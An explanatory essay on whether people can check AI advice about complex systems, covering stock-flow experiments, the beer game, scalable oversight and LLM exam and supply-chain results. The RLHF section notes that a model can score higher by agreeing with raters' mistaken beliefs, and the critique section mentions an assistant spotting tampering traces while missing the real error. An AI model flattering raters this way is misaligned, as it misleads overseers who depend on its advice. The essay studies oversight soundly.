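# Can humans oversee AI advice on complex systems they cannot mentally simulate?

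## What it takes to check advice about a complex system

In hospital waiting lists, power grids, national economies and the climate, quantities build up over time, actions take effect months or years after the decision, and the results change the conditions people were responding to. The people who run such systems have long relied on advisers, and more recently on computer models, to work out where a decision will lead. AI systems are now starting to give some of this advice. An overseer, which may be a person or a body, still has to accept, reject or correct it. But people are poor at mentally simulating such systems, which means working out in their heads how a system will change over time. An overseer may therefore have to judge advice without being able to work out what would happen if it were followed.

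In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates Cabinet approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisors, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before ministers and recommend what to do. The prime minister had announced in June 2025 that an AI system would join the Cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). The safeguards in the 2026 announcement cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and an approved set of sources, but they don't include a test of whether an impact assessment turns out to be right.

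Nesta, a British innovation charity, built Policy Atlas, an AI tool that finds and summarises evidence on policies, and tried it with 40 users at the health department and 10 at the Cabinet Office. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Kanders, 2026) reports that one research officer said the tool had saved a great deal of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This is only one user's account, but it describes AI speeding up the advice without speeding up the checking.

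### A waiting list

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients on its waiting list. Each week, family doctors refer 120 more and the clinic treats 100. The list is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates, like water in a tub. Referrals and treatments are *flows*, the rates at which a stock fills or drains. The list changes by the difference between the two flows, so it grows by 20 patients a week.

Now referrals fall to 110 a week. The list still grows, by 10 a week, because more people join it than leave it. Referrals would have to drop below 100 before it got any shorter. (Many people expect the list to shrink as soon as referrals do, an error that researchers call stock-flow failure.)

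An adviser recommends hiring. New staff take a year to train, after which the clinic can treat 130 patients a week. That year is a *delay*, the time between an action and its effect. The waiting list keeps growing during the delay, to 1,260 patients after six months and 1,520 after twelve, so a manager who judged the advice at six months would call it a failure. Once the new staff start, the clinic treats 20 more patients a week than it takes in, and the list should be empty 76 weeks later.

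But family doctors notice when a waiting list is short and send more patients to it. This is a *feedback loop*, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and either amplifies or opposes the first change. Here it opposes the change, because a shorter list attracts referrals that lengthen it again. Suppose that, from the day the new staff start, every drop of 50 patients in the list brings one extra referral a week. Once the list has fallen by 1,000, the clinic is getting 20 extra referrals a week. Inflow and outflow then match at 130 patients a week, so the list levels off at 520 and never reaches zero.

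| Week | List if referrals stay at 110 | List if a shorter list attracts referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 26 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 52 (new staff start) | 1,520 | 1,520 |
| 65 | 1,260 | 1,289 |
| 104 | 480 | 870 |
| 128 | 0 | 735 |

Three months after the new staff start, the two forecasts differ by 29 patients, which an ordinary bad week could account for. After a year, they differ by 390.

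Monks (2016), in *Operational research as implementation science*, drew a waiting list in much this way and added a loop in which specialists who see a long list find a little extra capacity. At the British mental health service Monks studied, another loop amplified the problem. Long waits led clinicians to spend time phoning patients who had not yet begun treatment, which made the waits even longer.

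Something close to the hiring example happened in the rheumatology department of a Dutch hospital. Roemeling, Ahaus and colleagues (2019), in *How improving access times had unforeseen consequences*, found that patients referred in the first 29 weeks of 2013 waited an average of 72 days for a first visit. The department then added an intern and, for seven weeks, a more experienced resident, and the average fell to 29 days. Local family doctors choose hospitals by their waiting times, and they responded almost at once, raising the number of new patients from about 13 a week to 28. Each new patient typically comes back four times in the following year, so 19 weeks at the higher rate meant about 1,100 extra follow-up appointments, most of them after the resident had left. Staff said that capacity problems did return, but the researchers had no reliable figures for the next year.

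The loop is not this strong everywhere. According to *How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis*, most studies find that shorter waits increase demand only slightly. *The effect of local hospital waiting times on GP referrals* covers urgent referrals for suspected cancer, and found no significant short-term change in a practice's referrals when its local waiting times changed. The Dutch doctors were choosing between hospitals, so much of the new demand had probably moved from elsewhere, while a doctor who suspects cancer has little reason to withhold a referral because of a queue. An adviser would be wrong to apply the Dutch loop to a cancer service or to leave it out of the Dutch plan, but either plan would still read perfectly well.

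Real hospitals have many waiting lists, and patients pass from one to another. That makes a hospital a *coupled system*, one whose parts affect one another, so nobody can predict one part without considering the others. *Process modelling of NHS cardiovascular waiting lists* describes a simulation of heart care in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) from first symptoms to treatment. In the simulation, adding operating sessions could worsen patient flow by creating a bottleneck at consultant appointments. Expanding just one step never shortened all the lists.

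### Why the advice is hard to check

The *horizon* of a piece of advice is the time between the advice and the outcome that somebody could judge it by. For the clinic, the horizon is about two years. For the British government's pledge to restore the NHS's 18-week waiting standard by July 2029, it is five years, two of which had passed when the Health Foundation published *Two years down, three to go* (2026).

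Long time horizons are harmful in themselves because nobody gets an early signal that something is going wrong. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) gives the example of a £3.7 billion British probation reform of 2014. The justice ministry paid 21 private companies according to whether offenders reoffended, but the reoffending data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute it to any one company. When the results came in, the share of offenders who reoffended had fallen slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender had risen by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Gilbert, who has seen policy made inside Downing Street, also suspects that some policymakers choose long horizons on purpose, so that no measurable result can embarrass them. If that's right, an overseer shouldn't assume that a long horizon is unavoidable.

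These decisions also tend to be made only once. A drug trial can compare thousands of patients given either the drug or a placebo, but a country has only one probation system and one climate. A pilot is sometimes possible (the ministry skipped one), but a pilot in one town would not show what happens when every town competes for the same staff.

An overseer also can't observe what another choice would have brought. Suppose the clinic's adviser predicted a waiting list of 480 after two years and the list stands at 870. The forecast was badly off, but the advice may still have been good, because with no hiring and referrals steady at 110, the list would have reached 2,040. That figure is calculated, though, and an overseer who doubts the adviser's model has the same reason to doubt the figure. The clinic's records also can't show whether it would have been better to pay a neighbouring hospital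 to take some patients.

With most machines, an engineer could avoid these difficulties by testing each component separately. This works less well, or not at all, when the components are coupled. For example, someone who tested a hospital's extra operating sessions on their own would count more operations per week and approve them, without checking how they affected the rest of the hospital.

### Human ratings and scalable oversight

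This problem affects the training of AI models as well as the final decision-maker. Much of a model's training as an assistant relies on human raters, who compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The answers raters prefer are close to good answers only as long as raters can tell good from bad. If raters wrongly believe that a waiting list shrinks whenever referrals fall, a model earns a higher score by agreeing with them.

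In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described two lines on a graph. As AI improves, the difficulty of the tasks it can take on rises, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around where the lines cross.

*Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, often with help from other AI. The term has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, about making good use of limited human oversight, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A shortage of reviewing hours and a shortage of ability need different remedies, because adding reviewers provides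 more hours but doesn't help if they all misjudge the system.

According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), several of the proposed methods split a hard judgement into simpler ones that people can make, then recombine the results. This seems harder to do for complex systems, because the error can lie in how the pieces combine. For example, it is true and easy to check that more operating sessions mean more operations, but a plan that relies on this may still lengthen the queue. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether the existing proposals work for open-ended research tasks. As of October 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research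 Priorities* (2026) also points out that developers could use the same methods to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

### Four checks

The overseer can do all of this without being able to write the plan. Leike argued that checking a recommendation is usually easier than producing one. Spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning, and a programmer who would have missed a bug can confirm it once somebody points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it. Leike allowed for exceptions, and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. The examples suggest that checking is harder when results take longer to arrive. A match ends with a score and a program can be run the same day, but the clinic's plan will not have a result for two years.

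An overseer who can't wait for the result has four kinds of check available.

The simplest check is to read the recommendation and judge whether it holds up. For some AI work in complex systems this is enough. The American grid operator PJM uses an AI tool called HyperQ to review applications from new power plants. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) describes one of its jobs as flagging applicants who may not have shown that they control their site. Staff can check a flag by opening the same documents. For the clinic, reading the plan would catch an adviser who thought that a waiting list gets shorter with 110 referrals and 100 treatments, but it would not reveal how many referrals a shorter list attracts.

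People can check more by inspecting the model behind the recommendation, if there is one they can open. Monks describes a hospital that wanted a new ward to relieve its emergency department, which was missing its four-hour target. Nobody knew how long clinicians would spend on each patient on the new ward, so the modellers simulated averages from two to seven hours, the range at similar wards elsewhere. The simulations showed that the ward would need between 30 and 70 beds. The hospital couldn't staff or house even 30, so managers dropped the plan. They didn't need to know the true average, because the plan failed across the whole range. In most cases, though, the recommendation changes somewhere within the plausible range. Inspection also reveals little about a cause the modellers left out, unless the person inspecting already suspects it. Governments have faced both difficulties for decades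 with integrated assessment models, which link the economy and the climate.

Another approach is to ignore the reasoning and score the adviser's past predictions. Its main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to understand much. But the overseer can only score predictions whose outcomes are already known, and most of those are short-range. In the waiting-list example, an adviser who knew about the referral loop and one who didn't would have nearly identical records three months after the new staff started.

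The last option is to have another AI look for flaws. It might write a critique of the advice, or argue against it in a debate before a human judge. It might also search for situations in which the adviser fails. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes this approach for AI systems already in use. Researchers can measure how much a critique helps. Leike described a randomised trial in which evaluators see either an original answer or a copy with a subtle flaw planted in it, and try to find the flaw with or without an AI assistant. In an experiment on text summaries, people given AI-written critiques found more flaws than people without them, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. An audience member objected that an assistant might detect traces of the tampering and miss the error itself, and Leike agreed that this was an open problem.

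For the clinic, a critic's most useful point would be that the plan ignores what family doctors will do when the list gets shorter. The overseer could confirm that omission in a minute. To find out whether it matters, the overseer would need data on how the local doctors behave, which may not exist until the list has shortened.

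## The bathtub and department store experiments

An overseer who judges a recommendation by reading it relies on their own sense of how stocks behave. Researchers have tested that sense since at least 2000, using problems far simpler than a waiting list that attracts its own referrals. Most of the problems have one stock, one inflow and one outflow, with no delays or feedback loops, and participants get all the data they need.

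The rule for such a system is short. If $S$ is the stock, $I$ the inflow and $O$ the outflow, then

$$S(T) = S(0) + \int_0^T \big(I(t) - O(t)\big)\,dt$$

The stock at time $T$ is the initial stock plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out. The *net inflow*, $I - O$, equals the stock's rate of change, $dS/dt$. As with the waiting list, a person can tell without calculus whether the stock is rising or falling by seeing which flow is larger.

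### The department store task

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave students a graph with two jagged lines showing how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. They asked in which minute the most people entered, in which minute the most left, when the most people were in the store, and when the fewest were. The first two questions only test whether someone can read the graph.

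The researchers also made a 12-minute version, whose numbers fit in a table. Participants saw at most the first three columns. The last two show what they had to work out themselves.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net inflow | People in store, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
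| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

You can find when the store is fullest without keeping a running total. More people enter than leave until minute 6, equal numbers enter and leave in minute 7, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest around minute 7. (The researchers accepted any answer within a minute of the right one.) The number of people in the store only rises before that point and only falls after it, so the store must be emptiest at either the start or the end. It gains 12 people before the peak and loses 24 afterwards, so it is emptiest at the end.

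On the 30-minute graph, the lines cross at minute 13, which is when the store is fullest. To find the emptiest moment, a participant has to compare the area between the lines before they cross with the area afterwards. The second area is twice as large. Twelve members of MIT's support staff looked at the two areas, and all of them picked the larger one.

The first group to do the full task was 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT's business school. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They read the graph well, with 96% finding when the most people entered and 95% when the most left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

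Many students mistakenly chose the moments when the store was filling or emptying fastest. For the fullest moment, 29% chose minute 8, when the number of people entering exceeded the number leaving by the widest margin, but the store went on filling for another five minutes. For the emptiest moment, 30% chose minute 17, when the store was emptying fastest. Most of the other wrong answers came from students who thought the graph didn't contain enough information.

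### Ruling out easier explanations

To test whether 30 minutes of jagged data was too much, Cronin and colleagues gave students from another year the 12-minute version as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. With the line graph, 52% found the fullest moment and 41% the emptiest, which was not a significant improvement. Students given the table or the text did no better. Those given the bar graph did best, at 69% and 55%, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

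An unfamiliar setting might also have caused the errors, so the researchers rewrote the story for 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some read about water running into a bathtub and some about the distance between two cars. Scores on the two stock questions averaged 28% and 26%, with no significant difference between the stories. With only 13 to 18 people per story, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from a familiar setting.

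Another experiment tested whether motivation would improve performance. At George Mason University, 32 undergraduates could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On the first try, 16% identified when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest, no better than students without this incentive. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers and had the students try again. Of the 27 who had missed when the store was fullest, only four got it right on the second attempt. Most had answered it correctly by the sixth attempt, but about one in six of the group never did. Many had been confident in their answers and reacted with disbelief when they learned they were wrong.

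The most discouraging result came from a warm-up exercise. Ten people a minute enter an empty store and five leave, and participants write down how many are inside after each of five minutes. The correct answers are 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got this wrong, and most of those 18 wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. They had calculated the net inflow correctly but reported it as the stock. None of the 18 then found the fullest moment in a simple version of the main task, while about half of those who got the warm-up right did.

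To see what people were doing instead of adding up the flows, Cronin and colleagues asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in the store beneath a graph of the flows. Each graph showed one of eight flow patterns, with the minutes marked but no numbers of people. The share of correct drawings ranged from 83% when both flows were constant to 19% when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve, and averaged 54%. Of the wrong drawings, 71% had exactly the same shape as the inflow or the net inflow. The researchers call this the *correlation heuristic*, the mistaken assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

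The heuristic sometimes gives the right answer. If the net inflow grows exponentially, as $e^{gt}$, the stock grows as $e^{gt}/g$, which is the same curve on a different scale. Many economic quantities grow roughly like this. America's federal deficit and national debt rose together for most of the period from 1950 to 2005, with a correlation of 0.80. Someone who has only seen a system grow may therefore have found the heuristic reliable for years. But it misleads them once the flow starts to fall, which is often what a policy is meant to achieve. A smaller deficit, for example, still adds to the debt, which falls only if the government runs a surplus.

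### Bathtubs and carbon dioxide

The drawing task is based on an earlier one in *Bathtub Dynamics* (Booth Sweeney and Sterman, 2000). A tub starts with 100 litres of water and drains at a constant 50 litres a second. The tap alternates between 75 litres a second and 25 litres a second, switching every four seconds. A correct graph of the water in the tub rises in a straight line to 200 litres, falls in a straight line back to 100, and repeats. In the preliminary results, MIT students scored an average of 77% on this task. When the inflow rose and fell gradually instead of switching, the average dropped to 48%, and fewer than half the students drew the water rising whenever more was coming in than going out.

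Mathematical training didn't always help. One participant with a doctorate in physics wrote the correct equations for the stock in the margin, then drew a curve unrelated to them.

Carbon dioxide in the air is also a stock, which emissions fill and oceans and plants drain. *Risk communication on climate* (Sterman, 2008) describes an experiment, first published in 2007, in which 212 MIT graduate students read a description of the climate taken from an official summary for policymakers. They then sketched the path of emissions that would stabilise carbon dioxide in the air. The researchers told them that emissions were roughly double net removal and had them estimate future removal first, which should have drawn their attention to both flows. Carbon dioxide stabilises only when emissions equal removal, yet 84% of the students drew patterns that broke this rule. Most thought it could level off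 while emissions still exceeded removal, which is like expecting a bathtub to stop filling while the tap runs faster than the drain.

In earlier versions of the task, Sterman and Booth Sweeney found that many people thought holding emissions near their current rate would stabilise the climate. Many also misjudged the delay, expecting temperatures to fall as soon as emissions did. If either belief were true, there would be much less reason to cut emissions early.

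People who work with a particular stock can still misunderstand it. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) gave 180 medical students either a medical or a general version of the department store graph. When the lines showed intravenous fluid going into a patient and urine coming out, a third of the medical students found when the patient's body held the most fluid, compared with 3% of other undergraduates. On questions about bone, blood glucose and body temperature, the medical students had no significant advantage. They did much better on the department store version, where about two-thirds found when the store held the most people.

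I'd be careful with some of these numbers.

The glucose version, for instance, treats the production of two hormones as the inflow and outflow of glucose, which gives a medical student good reason to hesitate. The students also averaged only a year and a half of medical school, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced doctors.

### Objections

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen argued in *On the importance of behavioral operational research* that the department store task misleads people who understand accumulation. The two easy questions prime participants to look for peaks, and the jagged lines have prominent ones. The "can't be determined" box suggests that the problem may have no answer, and the question about the emptiest moment is hard enough to make participants doubt themselves. None of the four questions asks directly whether the stock is rising or falling.

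The experiments tested this on students and members of the public at Helsinki University of Technology. In the first experiment, the revised version had smoother lines, no box and no questions about the flows. It began by asking when the number of people in the store increased and when it decreased, and 81% answered correctly. Then 88% correctly identified when the most people were in the store, compared with 41% of those given the original version.

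That is a huge difference, but the later experiments are less tidy.

| Experiment | What the revised version changed | Found fullest moment, revised | Found fullest moment, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth lines, no box, no flow questions, direct question first | 88% | 41% |
| 2 | As in 1, but with the jagged lines | 90% | not given |
| 3 | As in 2, but with the direct question split in two | 58% | 57% |
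| 4 | No question about the emptiest moment | 69% | 44% |
| 4 | Written explanation required | 70% | 44% |
| 4 | Both of these changes | 55% | 44% |

The third experiment, the largest with 219 people, removed the box and the flow questions and still found no gain. Its questionnaire was almost the same as the one in the second experiment, where 90% had succeeded but there was no comparison group. In the fourth, two changes that each helped on their own did not help significantly together. Wording clearly can matter a great deal, but Hämäläinen and colleagues did not establish which wording helps or why. *Does analytical thinking improve understanding of accumulation?* reports a separate experiment with 400 participants that also replicated the original failure. In that experiment, an analytical warm-up question improved the odds of a correct answer only marginally.

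The wording objection also doesn't easily explain the results of the drawing tasks. These had no box, no flow questions and no question about the emptiest moment, and nearly half of the MIT students still drew the store incorrectly. But 75% to 89% of the Helsinki participants could say when the number of people was rising and when it was falling if asked. Many educated adults know the rule but don't think to use it, so it seems too strong to say that most of them don't understand accumulation.

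Strohhecker, in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, raised a different doubt, about whether understanding accumulation matters for managing a real stock. At a German business school, 79 students answered stock-flow problems, scoring 49% on average, and played a game in which they ran a factory's inventory for 26 simulated weeks. Of the 72 usable games, 33 ended with higher costs than if the player had simply produced whatever customers had just ordered. Students who understood accumulation better tended to keep costs lower, but their scores explained only about 10% of the variation in costs. Once Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and economic knowledge, the relationship shrank to about a third of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

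That last analysis included 63 students, so its estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original effect. But the result weakens the assumption that people manage stocks badly because they misunderstand accumulation. It would also be unwise to choose overseers solely by whether they pass the department store task. However, the game measured how well people made their own decisions, while an overseer has to judge someone else's. Someone who confuses a stock with its flow will misread a forecast of that stock, even if they could run a factory well.

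### What training does

In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman tested students taking MIT's introductory course in system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops produce a system's behaviour. A few weeks into the course, after two class sessions on stocks and flows, some reading and one assignment, 167 students did the drawing task. Of their drawings, 25% were wrong, compared with 46% for the previous year's students, who had done the task on their first day. The share of all students who used the correlation heuristic was 13%, compared with 33% the year before.

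This is a good result for a few hours of teaching. But 41% still got the hardest patterns wrong, and the students took the test in the same classroom, soon after the assignment, when stocks and flows were an obvious thing to think about. Sterman didn't test whether they would recognise a stock in a budget or a newspaper a year later. Earlier studies of training had mixed results, and in one, students did worse after the course than before.

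*How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of people who learned by building or using such models. It found that gains in understanding can be fragile, and that people can perform better without understanding more. Few studies showed that the learning improves real decisions. An organisation could reasonably give its overseers a short course, but should probably not rely on it to make their intuitions trustworthy.

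### AI models take the exam

The AI giving the advice may or may not do better than people on these problems. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three AI models the midterm and final exams from a graduate course at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Each model received the exam as a PDF, with a single instruction to answer the questions. Yücel, who taught the course, graded the answers and compared them with those of the 28 students who had taken it in 2024.

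| | Midterm | Final | Midterm question on drawing stocks and flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 78 | 72 | 80 |
| Gemini 3 | 76 | 76 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 60 | 67 | 13 |
| Class average | 67 | 59 | 91 |

ChatGPT and Gemini beat the class average on both exams. They did well on short answers, and could generally identify stocks and flows and write equations for them. All three models did worse than the students on the midterm question about finding a stock's path from a graph of its flows, and the net flow from a graph of the stock. Many untrained adults failed a similar task, but these students had been studying it for weeks.

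The models lost many of these marks because they described the graphs in words instead of drawing them. Çetiner and colleagues judged most of the descriptions reasonable, so the low scores probably understate what the models had worked out. The researchers also regard the results as a lower bound, since they gave the models almost no guidance. With only one midterm and one final, they couldn't tell how much a model's score would vary from exam to exam. The scores do show that a model can be better than the average graduate student at the subject as a whole and still lose marks on one of its most basic skills. An overseer impressed by the model's verbal answers would have had little warning of this.

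Drawing a predicted path helps people oversee advice as well as mark answers. "The list will rise for a while and then decline" could describe a peak in March or one two years later. A drawn path commits the adviser to a date, and anyone can check the path against the flows. Some AI systems go further and build whole simulation models for people to inspect.

### Judging advice by whether it feels right

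When the clinic's referrals have fallen but still exceed treatments, one adviser might predict that the waiting list will shrink and another that it will keep growing. The first prediction matches the fall in referrals, so it will feel right to anyone using the correlation heuristic, and the second, which is correct, will seem like a mistake.

The experiments found large numbers of people making the same error, so a committee of overseers could easily agree on the wrong adviser. This is worse than random error, which would sometimes favour the good adviser and sometimes the bad one, so that a second opinion would help to cancel it out. The overseers' confidence would not be much of a guide either, because many of the George Mason students couldn't believe they were wrong.

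An overseer can do better by asking for both flows and checking which is larger. This takes only a minute, and most of the Helsinki participants managed something like it when asked directly. The check is enough to reject the first adviser on the clinic today, but it is not enough for advice about the clinic in two years' time, because both flows are then forecasts and the inflow depends on how family doctors respond to the list. The overseer can confirm that the predicted list follows from the predicted flows without knowing whether those flows are right.

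## The beer game, played by people and by AI agents

In the bathtub and department store tasks, people were given both flows and asked about the stock. A manager has to choose one of the flows, wait weeks for the choice to take effect, and cope with other people who are doing the same. The beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, includes all of these difficulties. Its rules are fixed, so researchers can run it repeatedly, first with people and now with AI agents.

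Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, which orders from the wholesaler, which orders from the distributor, which orders from the factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. The beer arrives at least three weeks later, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each firm pays 50 cents a week for every case in stock and a dollar a week for every case it owes its customer. The players want to keep the whole chain's costs down, but they are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

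*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. Customer demand changed only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in week 5. The teams spent an average of $2,028, while a simulated team that had only the players' information and followed a simple ordering rule spent $204. The lowest possible cost was too hard to calculate and may be lower still.

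| Average of 11 games | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of weekly orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Cost (dollars) | – | 383 | 635 | 630 | 380 |
| Cost for the simulated team (dollars) | – | 46 | 50 | 54 | 54 |

Orders swing more widely the further a firm is from the customer, which researchers call the *bullwhip effect*. After customers doubled their purchases once, the factory's orders rose to eight times their starting level and then collapsed.

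### What players forget to count

Sterman proposed that players order what they expect to sell, plus part of whatever they are short of:

$$O_t = \max\big(0,\ \hat{L}_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, SL_t)\big)$$

$O_t$ is the number of cases ordered in week $t$, which can't be negative. $S_t$ is the beer in store minus any unfilled orders. $SL_t$ is the *supply line*, the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. $S'$ is the total the player is aiming for, covering both the beer they want in store and the part of the supply line they take into account. $\alpha$ is the share of the shortfall that they order each week.

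The player expects sales of $\hat{L}_t$ and updates this forecast each week using the formula $\hat{L}_t = \theta L_{t-1} + (1-\theta)\hat{L}_{t-1}$, where $L_{t-1}$ is last week's incoming orders and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the forecast responds to them.

The most important number is $\beta$, the share of the supply line that the player counts. A player with $\beta = 1$ counts every case on its way, while one with $\beta = 0$ forgets each order until it arrives, like the hungry diner in Sterman's example who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes.

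When Sterman fitted the rule to each player's orders, the average $\beta$ was 0.34, so players counted about a third of what they had already ordered. Only five counted more than two-thirds. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders, a good fit for such a simple description of people under time pressure.

To see the effect of forgetting the supply line, suppose a firm has been selling and ordering four cases of beer a week and likes to have 12 in store. Beer arrives three weeks after the firm orders it, and the supplier never runs out. In week 1, sales jump to eight cases a week and stay there. Two possible managers both realise at once that sales will stay at eight, and both try to make up the whole shortfall each week ($\alpha = 1$), but one ignores the supply line and the other counts all of it. The table shows the beer in store after each week's delivery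 and sales, followed by that week's order.

| Week | In store, supply line ignored | Order | In store, supply line counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
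| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

In week 1, the manager who ignores the supply line is four cases short and orders 8 + 4 = 12. None of that beer has arrived by week 2, when the firm is eight cases short, so the manager orders 8 + 8 = 16. That order includes the four cases missing in week 1 again. By week 3 the order is 20. Then all of this beer arrives, the firm ends up with 32 cases, and the manager orders nothing for four weeks. In week 12 the firm runs out again and the cycle restarts. Customers bought eight cases every week, but the supplier saw orders climb to 20, fall to zero and climb again. If the supplier reacts the same way, its own orders will swing even more.

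The other manager is also four cases short in week 1, but notices that the next two deliveries will bring only four cases each when the firm needs eight. This manager orders 20 cases, with eight for weekly demand, four for the current shortage and eight to make up for the two small deliveries. After that, ordering eight a week is enough.

An overseer who saw only the week 1 orders would probably question the wrong manager, because ordering 20 cases looks like panic when the firm sells eight. Two weeks later the other manager also orders 20, and that order is a mistake. Nobody can judge an order by its size alone, but the overseer could check either one in a minute by asking what the firm expects to sell, what it has in stock and what is already on its way.

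Some of Sterman's players behaved much like these two managers. One factory player ignored the supply line completely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory's rose from 4 to 50, and it later had 69 cases in stock. A factory player on another team counted the whole supply line. That team's distributor was even more erratic, with orders peaking at 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

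After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a large rise and then a fall, and some expressed strong disbelief when they saw the real figures. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and many thought better demand forecasts would fix the problem. The manager in the example had a perfect forecast from week 1 and still over-ordered. An overseer who asks the people involved what went wrong could therefore spend a lot of money on forecasting without stopping the swings.

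Sterman doubted that managers of real firms forget what they have on order. The problem is more likely to appear across a whole market, as in commercial property, where each developer knows its own projects but not everyone else's.

### Experience gives little protection

Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, tested 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, on a simulated fishery. Overfishing is usually explained by competition, because any fisher who holds back leaves more fish for a rival. Moxnes removed this problem by giving each participant exclusive rights to the fish. They still built 60% too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the fish stock to 15% below its best level. Working in the industry didn't prevent these expensive mistakes, though novices might have done worse.

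The evidence from the beer game is similar. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which students and experienced managers got comparable results.

Good advice may not be enough either. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes (2009) repeated an earlier experiment but gave participants two conflicting pieces of advice. The "populist" advice reflected the usual misunderstandings, and the other was close to the best policy. Strong allegations from an "activist" worked better than a "systems analyst" explaining stocks and flows. This suggests that an AI adviser may not win over its overseers by explaining the system to them.

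### AI agents play the game

Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents, each running on its own copy of the same language model. Each week of the game, a program gave each agent its inventory, its unfilled orders and the latest order from its customer, and the agent replied with the number of cases to order. The researchers ran each setup 30 times with identical customer demand. They compared the results with games played under the same conditions by 12 cohorts of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people.

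| Player | Average cost over 20 weeks (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 |
| Qwen-3 4B, told what customers bought and given a spending limit | 652 |

The best setup's costs were 80% lower than the student teams'. It used a small model, but it isn't clear which one, because the paper's text lists Qwen-3 4B and its results table lists Qwen2.5 3B. Costs were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, which suggests that newer models could do better still.

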